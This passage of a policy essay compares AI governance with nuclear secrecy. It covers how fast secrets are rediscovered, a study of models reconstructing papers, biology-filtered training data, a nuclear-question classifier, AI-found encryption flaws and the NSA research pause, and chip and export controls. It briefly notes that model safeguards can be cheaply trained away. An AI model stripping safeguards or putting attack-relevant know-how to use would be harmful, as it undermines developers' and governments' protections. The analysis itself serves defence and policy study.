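| No existence proof, leak rate of 0.2 per year | 2.5 years | 5.5 months |
| After an existence proof, no leaks | 20 months | 2 months |
| After an existence proof, leak rate of 0.2 per year | 15 months | 1.9 months |

With the faster searchers, stopping every leak before an existence proof adds about 17 days instead of two and a half years. This assumes that AI doesn't help thieves. If AI also made leaks ten times as frequent, stopping them would add three months.

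AI is unlikely to speed up every search equally. In an earlier example, a secret was equally likely to be easy to find, at a rate of 0.09 for each group, or hard, at 0.01. If AI makes the search ten times as fast in the easy case and no faster in the hard one, the average life of the secret falls only from about 14 years to 12.6. But the chance of losing it within a year rises from 17 per cent to 51 per cent, so a government that tracked only the average life would miss most of the change.

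Groups that rediscover the same result may also be less independent than before, because laboratories in different countries now use the same few AI models, or models trained on much the same text. A better model could help all of them at once.

The formula still covers only ideas, but someone who finds a flaw in encryption may need only computers to exploit it.

### Recovering ideas from earlier papers

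Nobody has measured how much AI actually speeds up rediscovery. But *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do its basic task, which is to reach somebody else's idea from what people knew beforehand. The study used 643 recent papers, 120 from a leading machine-learning conference and the rest from Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics.

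For each paper, the researchers collected the cited works that predated it and gave the models only those works' titles and abstracts, under neutral labels. Each model then proposed five ideas. Other models judged whether each proposal matched the real paper's title and abstract. Some earlier tests had made the task easier by giving models background material drawn from the paper.

Between 3.4 and 15 per cent of the proposals from seven leading models of July 2026 matched the real idea, depending on the model and the field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, at 13.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues then combined the four best models. Each proposed five ideas, the others criticised them, and a tournament reduced the twenty candidates to five. Of those, 36 per cent matched the real idea, about 2.4 times the rate of the best single model.

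The tournament helped distinguish the right idea from the wrong ones, a problem that had held up the French hydrogen bomb. Chen and colleagues have not fully separated the effect of the models' criticism from the effect of having more candidates to choose from.

A model could also score well by remembering a paper instead of working out its idea, because the rules kept the paper out of the prompt but could not keep it out of the training data. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. On these papers, 31.1 per cent of the four-model team's ideas still matched. Memory may have helped a little with the older papers, or the newer ones may have been harder.

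A paper's list of references also leaks information, and this leakage is harder to remove. Scientists finish the list after they have had the idea, so it points towards that idea. Such a list can be valuable even if every item on it is public, like the one censors cut from the Livermore report. A model that had to choose its own reading from the whole of physics would presumably do worse than one given the list.

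In other respects the scores may understate what the models can do. They measure the share of proposals that match, so a model that scores 13.3 per cent could have had at least one good guess for anything from 13 to 67 per cent of the papers. Developers have also released stronger models since July. On the other hand, the judges disagreed a good deal about the team's ideas, and the Claude and GPT models judged them more favourably than the two Chinese ones did. Even when a summary matches, somebody still has to do the proof or the experiment.

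Outside a test, where nobody gives searchers a reading list, a rumour can still help direct their search. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in September 2026 that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a massive AI-powered effort. Others may then solve the problem before the original researchers have got what they hoped from it.

Weak evidence that a problem is solvable is more useful than it used to be, because AI makes it easier to act on. A state that had proof a hydrogen bomb was possible still had to fund a large weapons programme to build one. Someone with a capable AI model can start working from a rumour the same evening and loses little if it is false.

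Tao fears that researchers will stop telling one another about promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. If he is right, scientists' wish for credit, which worked against secrecy in 1939, may now lead them to say nothing until they have finished.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

A developer might make a model safer by leaving dangerous subjects out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on the full dataset. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats.

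A program searched the training data for warning terms drawn from a collection of relevant papers. The strictest version removed every document it flagged, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A milder version had a small AI model review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. In one of the two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The filtered models also largely resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model lasted less than a tenth as long.

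This matters most for open models, because knowledge that a model never learned is missing from every copy.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defence in the study stopped every attack, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one of several layers of protection.

The experiment also could not show whether a filtered model would rediscover what it had not read, because these models were too weak to do so. A much stronger filtered model would be in roughly the position of the Livermore recruits. Filtering should work best on facts that people can learn only from experiments, and worst on results that can be derived from textbooks, as mathematical results can.

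A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for dangerous questions. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a program, called a classifier, that tries to separate questions about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons.

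Because Anthropic could not see the secrets, the agency drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with the company. In early tests on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95 per cent of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. It probably performs less well on real conversations, which are less tidy.

The approach suits nuclear weapons because officials have known for decades which questions are dangerous. Nobody can list the dangerous questions about a discovery that hasn't been made yet, so if a model finds something dangerous and new, its developer has to decide what to do afterwards. This happened in 2026 in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret.

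### The discovery that GCHQ kept secret

Cryptography had already provided one of the clearest cases of independent rediscovery. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, showed that in principle they did not need to. In what is now called public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

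Ellis did not have a practical method. His younger colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found two, but GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. By then, American academics had found the same ideas independently, and the internet depended on them.

| Result | In secret at GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
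| A way to lock messages with a public key | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way for strangers to agree on a key | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The average gap is four years, close to the five years in the example with four groups. The academics did this without any public evidence that it was possible. A search ten times as fast would have taken about five months.

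These figures cannot give a general rate because GCHQ acknowledged the work only after other people had made it famous. Its files may still hold discoveries that outsiders have not repeated, and including them would lengthen the average time to rediscovery. Estimating how hard the hydrogen bomb was from the five countries that built one has the same problem.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods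 and the exact dates of the discoveries.

This looks like independent rediscovery, but the companies did not say they had found the same weaknesses. They may have developed similar abilities at about the same time and used them to find different weaknesses. Ideas may also have passed between the two companies through staff or gossip. Without the dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the first finder was the only one.

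In the blog post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) asks whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, already knew what the companies found. If it did, the companies repeated a secret official discovery, as the academics had in the 1970s.

The findings seem serious but well short of a general collapse of encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that progress was much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, though they wanted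 businesses to upgrade quickly.

The upgrade is to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards.

The weaknesses are also unrelated to four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. One paper describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that this attack does not break the American standards.

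Anthropic therefore published one set of results and withheld another. This makes sense if only the withheld flaws would help someone attack systems people use now. Many readers could easily have confused the two sets, since the government's warning came two days after the lattice papers.

### Pauses and proposed rules

The companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. It stayed secret for months, then came out within a week. On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that might break encryption (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

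On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies backed the call for faster upgrades. A cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

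The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

The most detailed account is a Reuters story of 6 December, republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

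The same people described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would also be the first to see any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

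The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Requiring them for cryptography would be the strictest American limit on the technology since the export controls of the 1990s, which Daniel Bernstein fought in court. Government review before publication has a milder precedent from the early 1980s, when American cryptographers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA and were free to ignore its advice.

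OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that government officials were right to decide that they should determine "who sees what when". OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A pause by agreement avoids the legal difficulties of *United States v. Progressive*. No judge has had to decide whether the government could have ordered the research to stop, and officials did not have to prove that the research was dangerous. But such a pause is harder for outsiders to examine. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares the NSA's part in this to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the cooperation on encryption but admits he does not know why officials keep the wider arrangement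 hidden.

### Conflicting accounts

The NSA disputes reports that it asked companies to pause research into encryption, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026). The denial may be narrower than it sounds, because the agency could have asked for a pause on one subject and still truthfully say that it was not slowing AI as a whole.

The NSA probably did make a request of this kind, since three news organisations have reported it, although they may have relied on some of the same sources. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether they all did. The joint statement does not mention a request or a pause. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic defend testing models' cryptographic abilities as good practice, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

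Officials also described the danger differently. In a joint announcement, the three federal bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a flaw that is too expensive to exploit today can still be a significant threat to records that must stay secret for twenty years. The NSA's notice was mainly for people who keep such records.

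### Is delay worth the cost?

Secrecy is more useful for a flaw in encryption than for a bomb design, because defenders can make the flaw almost worthless by switching to encryption based on different mathematics. The secret only has to last until they have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027.

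The rediscovery model gives a rough idea of what such a delay could achieve. If outsiders need six months on average to find a flaw, it has about a 31 per cent chance of staying hidden for the seven months to the end of June 2027. If they need five years, the chance is 89 per cent. For an organisation that takes three years to upgrade, the chance that the flaw stays hidden long enough is well under 1 per cent at the faster rate and about 55 per cent at the slower one. At the faster rate, secrecy would mostly help organisations that can upgrade quickly, and would do much less for hospitals or local governments with old equipment.

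Delay also partly protects old messages. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading encryption cannot protect data they have already copied, but most secrets matter less as they age, so the damage shrinks the longer it takes anyone to read them.

However, officials cannot persuade people to upgrade without giving a reason, and giving it reveals that there are weaknesses to find and that AI models can find them. Every foreign code-breaking agency and AI company has known this since 2 December. Advice about what to replace also narrows the search, even if nobody names the flaws. Rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were already circulating online, and if Tao is right, rumours alone would have led many people to start looking.

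The American campaign in 1960 to classify centrifuge research drew attention to the centrifuge in much the same way. The warning about encryption is easier to defend because it prompts people to remove the danger by switching to safer encryption, whereas no country could make centrifuges harmless by switching to something else.

Many experts oppose the NSA's proposals. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. The two companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed.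 In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry figures and independent experts said the controls would harm national security.

The case for delay, like General Groves's case for nuclear secrecy, does not depend on keeping mathematics secret for ever, which Soghoian is right to say nobody can do. It is harder to say whether stopping American research delays other countries at all. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead, or a third if the lead is six months, as several estimates in the previous section suggest.

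Pausing research rather than publication makes more sense if the companies cannot protect their results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. In the model, a pause lowers the leak rate because there is less to steal, but it does not slow foreign groups' own searches. It also keeps American researchers from finding the remaining flaws while there is still time to fix them. Leo Szilard's 1939 scheme, by contrast, delayed only publication.

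Clearances would cause other problems. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. The "born secret" doctrine can have the same effect.

The evidence favours withholding attack methods for a limited time over halting the search for flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding theirs. A small team with strict security could keep looking for flaws, as the NSA reportedly wanted, if it promptly told the affected systems' maintainers what it found. The NSA may not be the best judge of when to tell them, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a flaw is most useful to a code-breaker before anyone fixes it. Soghoian thinks the government's process for weighing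 secrecy against safety is already biased. He wants officials to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

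## Controlling chips, models and materials instead of ideas

Unlike flawed encryption, the physics behind the atomic bomb could not be replaced. By early 1946, some advisers to the American government doubted that keeping it secret would protect anyone for long, so they looked for something other than knowledge to control.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, which included General Groves, to study the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, did most of the work, and Oppenheimer supplied the physics. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Its last part, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, took it as generally accepted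 that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the first Soviet test came after three and a half years.

Like most people, the consultants first considered inspection, but they unanimously decided that it could not work by itself if each government kept its own nuclear plants. One gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, since it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors also could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Iraq's electromagnetic plants later escaped notice even though their principle was well known.

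Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to governments and companies. It would do its own research so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. The plants would be spread among several countries. If a government seized one, other countries would see it and have time to respond.

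The plan depended on uranium being indispensable for atomic energy, which gave the problem "definable boundaries". The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The plan also relied on Oppenheimer's hope that a treatment could make reactor fuel useless for bombs but still usable in power stations, which would have separated safe work from dangerous work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these early proposals, call the reliance on this idea misguided.

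The United States would have had to share its secrets in stages, with weapon construction last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year programme, which is at the low end of estimates of the time Soviet spies saved. The consultants thought the disclosures worthwhile because continued secrecy would itself be "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction".

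### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the report but insisted on adding punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so it did not need to change its position.

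The dispute over the veto was probably not decisive. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act whatever the Security Council did. His better objection was to the order of the steps, which began with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs. Wallace said that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

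Zaidi and Dafoe see a more general obstacle in inspections. Any thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet industry to foreigners, which Stalin considered a grave danger. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have saved the Baruch Plan. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, and many American officials expected the United States to keep its lead for years.

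In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, according to documents from his papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Wilson Center treats this as an attempt to make the Soviet position harder to criticise, which is more plausible than seeing it as a missed opportunity. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

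The plan therefore failed before anyone could test whether controlling uranium would work. The UN commission closed in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls "much weaker", began work in 1957. Governments kept their plants and inspectors checked the material in them, an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had considered inadequate. It has worked better than they expected, partly because, as Boudreaux argues in one of the works that Hatz reviews, the superpowers came to share an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

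### Are AI chips like fissile material?

Many people who want to control AI see the specialised chips that train and run AI models as the equivalent of uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are sceptical of most nuclear comparisons but accept this one up to a point. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material or train an advanced model without advanced chips, and the United States and China hold more than two thirds of the world's computing power. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", which borrows from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out.

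The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Inspectors measure what enters and leaves a plant | Inspectors can count them, if they know where to look |
| Detection | Radiation can help | No radiation, but large data centres are conspicuous |
| Substitution | None for a nuclear weapon | Weaker chips can do the work with more time and electricity |
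| Use | A bomb destroys its material | A chip can train one model after another |
| Amount needed | Changes little | Falls as methods improve |

In most of these respects a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium. Both keep producing something valuable for as long as they run, and a few running for a long time can do the work of many running briefly. A training run that takes three months on a full set of chips would take two years on an eighth of them. An inspector therefore has to know how many chips a company has and how it has used them.

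The centrifuge is a discouraging precedent, since Kemp found that many countries built it with modest means. But advanced chips are much harder to make, and only a few countries can produce them. Governments therefore have a degree of control over chips that they no longer had over basic centrifuges by the 1980s.

Chips also have no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no measurement of a chip shows what it will be used for. Klyman and Piliero say that the same AI system could help a chemist find a medicine or help a terrorist make a nerve agent, whereas civil and military nuclear programmes are sharply distinct. They overstate how distinct the nuclear programmes are. The consultants of 1946 wrote that peaceful and military atomic work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", which was why they wanted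 an international owner.

### What chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres elsewhere. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nuclear suppliers never faced this difficulty because enriched uranium can't be used remotely.

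China's other option is to make its own chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. Still, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips were already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models, though running a finished model is less demanding than training a new one.

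A fourteenfold gap in computing capacity corresponds to about twelve months of progress at the combined rate given earlier. Most estimates put Chinese models closer behind than that. The fourteenfold figure compares only one site in each country, and Chinese developers have also rented foreign chips and learned from American models. Chip controls seem to have limited China's computing capacity more than the capabilities of its best models.

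### A threshold that goes out of date

Many proposals would apply only to training runs above some amount of compute. Suppose that a government sets its threshold today at *C*, the compute needed to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as one estimate of past progress suggests, then after *t* months it is

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8).

The amount of compute needed halves every eight months, so after two years a developer could train the same model with an eighth of *C*, well below the threshold. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen at this rate, it would have dropped more than 30,000-fold in ten years, and inspectors could not have kept track of the uranium.

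Developers also acquire more chips. Gan assumes for illustration that the total supply of AI computing power doubles every six months, or 16-fold in two years. If a developer's own supply grew that fast while the compute needed to train a given model fell to an eighth, it could in two years train a model that would today require 128 times the compute it has.

The government can respond by lowering the threshold, but it will then have to watch many more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. It will also have to guess how far to lower the threshold, because the eight-month figure is an average for the general performance of language models up to 2023, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall at a different rate.

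A fixed threshold is still useful for a while. Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models, so new abilities tend to appear first in very large training runs, which are the easiest to find. The threshold can give a government early notice of an ability and perhaps a year or two to prepare before smaller developers have it.

An agreement to stop training more capable models has a similar problem. In a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China would pause for five years while inspectors counted chips and checked that all training took place in audited data centres. Gan points out that chips would keep accumulating during the pause. If one side then broke the agreement in secret, it could advance faster than it could have when the pause began, and the other side would have less time to notice and respond.

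In Gan's worked example, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, while one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, the two sides have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement stops being worth its cost in the nineteenth month, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, still well short of five years, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

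These figures follow from invented inputs, so only the direction of the effect is informative. A pact that also limited chip production should last longer. But Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors learn a country's secrets, which helped make the Baruch Plan unacceptable to Stalin. A company that has spent heavily on secret training methods might object to inspectors for the same reason.

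### Controlling finished models

Once a developer has trained a model, a government can try to control the model itself. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers, including Americans, after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. AI companies do not normally need to know their users' nationality, and the firm advised them to consider whether they now had to check it.

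The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's (2026) Fox Business report, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had lasted less than three weeks. It worked quickly because Anthropic kept the model weights and sold only access to the models, so it could cut off all users at once.

No company can do that once it has published its weights or they have leaked. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on intangible goods such as software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. The American controls on encryption software in the 1990s are one example. A file can cross a border without going through customs, and whoever receives it can make more copies for almost nothing.

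The nuclear inspectors' method of looking for missing material also fails for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. According to Hatz, even Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on computing, see this as a limit of the comparison with uranium. A country that obtains the weights still needs some chips to run the model, but it can skip the training that chip controls were meant to prevent. A government therefore has to protect the weights before they spread, especially since, as Klyman and Piliero note, people can cheaply train away a model's safeguards.

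On 16 October 2026, China proposed a different boundary for export controls, which would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models and computing clusters. The draft would control the deployment of a restricted model overseas but let foreigners use one through a website or an app. It would also exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot recall what anyone can download. The American born-secret doctrine makes less allowance for this. But the exemption also leaves much outside the Chinese controls, because the best open models are Chinese. It could even give developers a reason to publish, if releasing a technology before the controls apply exempts it.

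The Chinese draft allowed foreigners to use models over the internet, while the American order restricted this. China's choice makes sense if the main worry is permanently losing control of a technology, since a company can cut off a foreign customer but cannot take back a copy. The American order makes more sense if the worry is what a foreigner might do with the model right away, such as breaking into a computer network. Access also allows distillation, so a government that permits it may lose some of the technology anyway.

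### Does the nuclear analogy help?

The differences between chips and uranium are part of a wider argument about whether to compare AI with nuclear weapons at all. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She shows how far they have spread within government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

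Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the power of individuals. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a nuclear attack follows directly from the order, while any harm from a released model comes later, through users the company does not control. The public can also use and improve a released model, which has no counterpart in nuclear weapons. She wants the government to have room and time to deal with the dangers, and a race modelled on the Manhattan Project would tend to reduce both.

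Klyman and Piliero also think the differences matter more. They point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so a government cannot simply stop development as it could stop its own weapons programme. They would rather limit what countries do with AI than who has it. One precedent they cite is a Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which American and Soviet ships kept their capabilities but gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could similarly give notice of large training runs. That would be easier to negotiate than a ban, although the parties would have to agree on what counts as large and keep revising the definition.

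Hatz replies to critics of this kind that a comparison can be useful because two things differ. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, finding out why teaches us something. Nuclear history also supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. And it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since a government with a monopoly on the bomb once seriously considered giving it up.

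This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute. If similarities and differences both count as lessons, a comparison with almost any technology would pass the test. The comparison is useful when it changes a decision. For example, someone planning an inspection agency for AI might notice that copying model weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves no gap in an inventory. But they could also work that out from how computer files behave, without knowing anything about uranium. The better reason for the work Hatz reviews is her last one, that policymakers already use the analogy. They are more likely to misuse it if they know only that the Manhattan Project succeeded.

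Gibbons and Hatz disagree less than they seem to. Gibbons objects mainly to slogans in favor of a race, and many of the scholars in Hatz's review draw on the failures of the nuclear age.

### What secrecy costs

Controls on chips and materials do not remove the temptation to keep ideas secret too, and the early nuclear years show how that secrecy can harm a government's judgment. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how General Groves used his control of information to win arguments. He believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need many years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard disagreed, but the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly. Others found it hard to challenge Groves because he presumably knew more than they did. Truman accepted Groves's view, which turned out to be wrong.

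Secrecy confused the armed forces too. In January 1946 the military drew up a plan for war with the Soviet Union that called for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The size of the stockpile was so secret that the planners did not know it.

Even trying to retract a disclosure could help the other side. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but the Soviet government compared the two editions and learned which passage the Americans regretted publishing.

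The damage to trust was harder to measure. When news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, public and government support for international control fell, and people with access to secrets gained influence over those without it. Some scientists became less willing to speak up for cooperation. Secrecy had probably made the panic worse, since few people could judge how much the spies had taken. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation, as when President Nixon privately explored an unpopular agreement with China.

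International control of materials requires considerable openness. The consultants of 1946 thought foreign delegates had to know enough about atomic energy to be sure the Americans were not hiding anything important. Any agreement on AI chips would raise the same difficulty, because a country that refuses to explain how it trains its models cannot easily prove it is complying.

Secrecy can also make it harder to make a technology safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union a type of lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Klyman and Piliero would like rivals to share AI safety methods in the same way. According to Hatz's summary of a study by Ding, simple methods are easy to share, but complex ones require experts from both sides to work together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information. AI safety methods are likely to be among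 the complex ones, since a method for controlling a model may reveal how its developer built it.

A leading AI developer may be unable to keep a long lead through secrecy. Ord (2022) studies the atomic bomb, including cases where secrecy worked, failed and backfired, and by Hatz's account Ord thinks leaks would keep an AI developer's rivals close behind. Some people have suggested that the leader could rely on secrecy to keep its lead and do most of its safety work just before it builds a very powerful system. If it did so and its rivals stayed close, it would have to choose between skipping that work and letting a rival overtake it.
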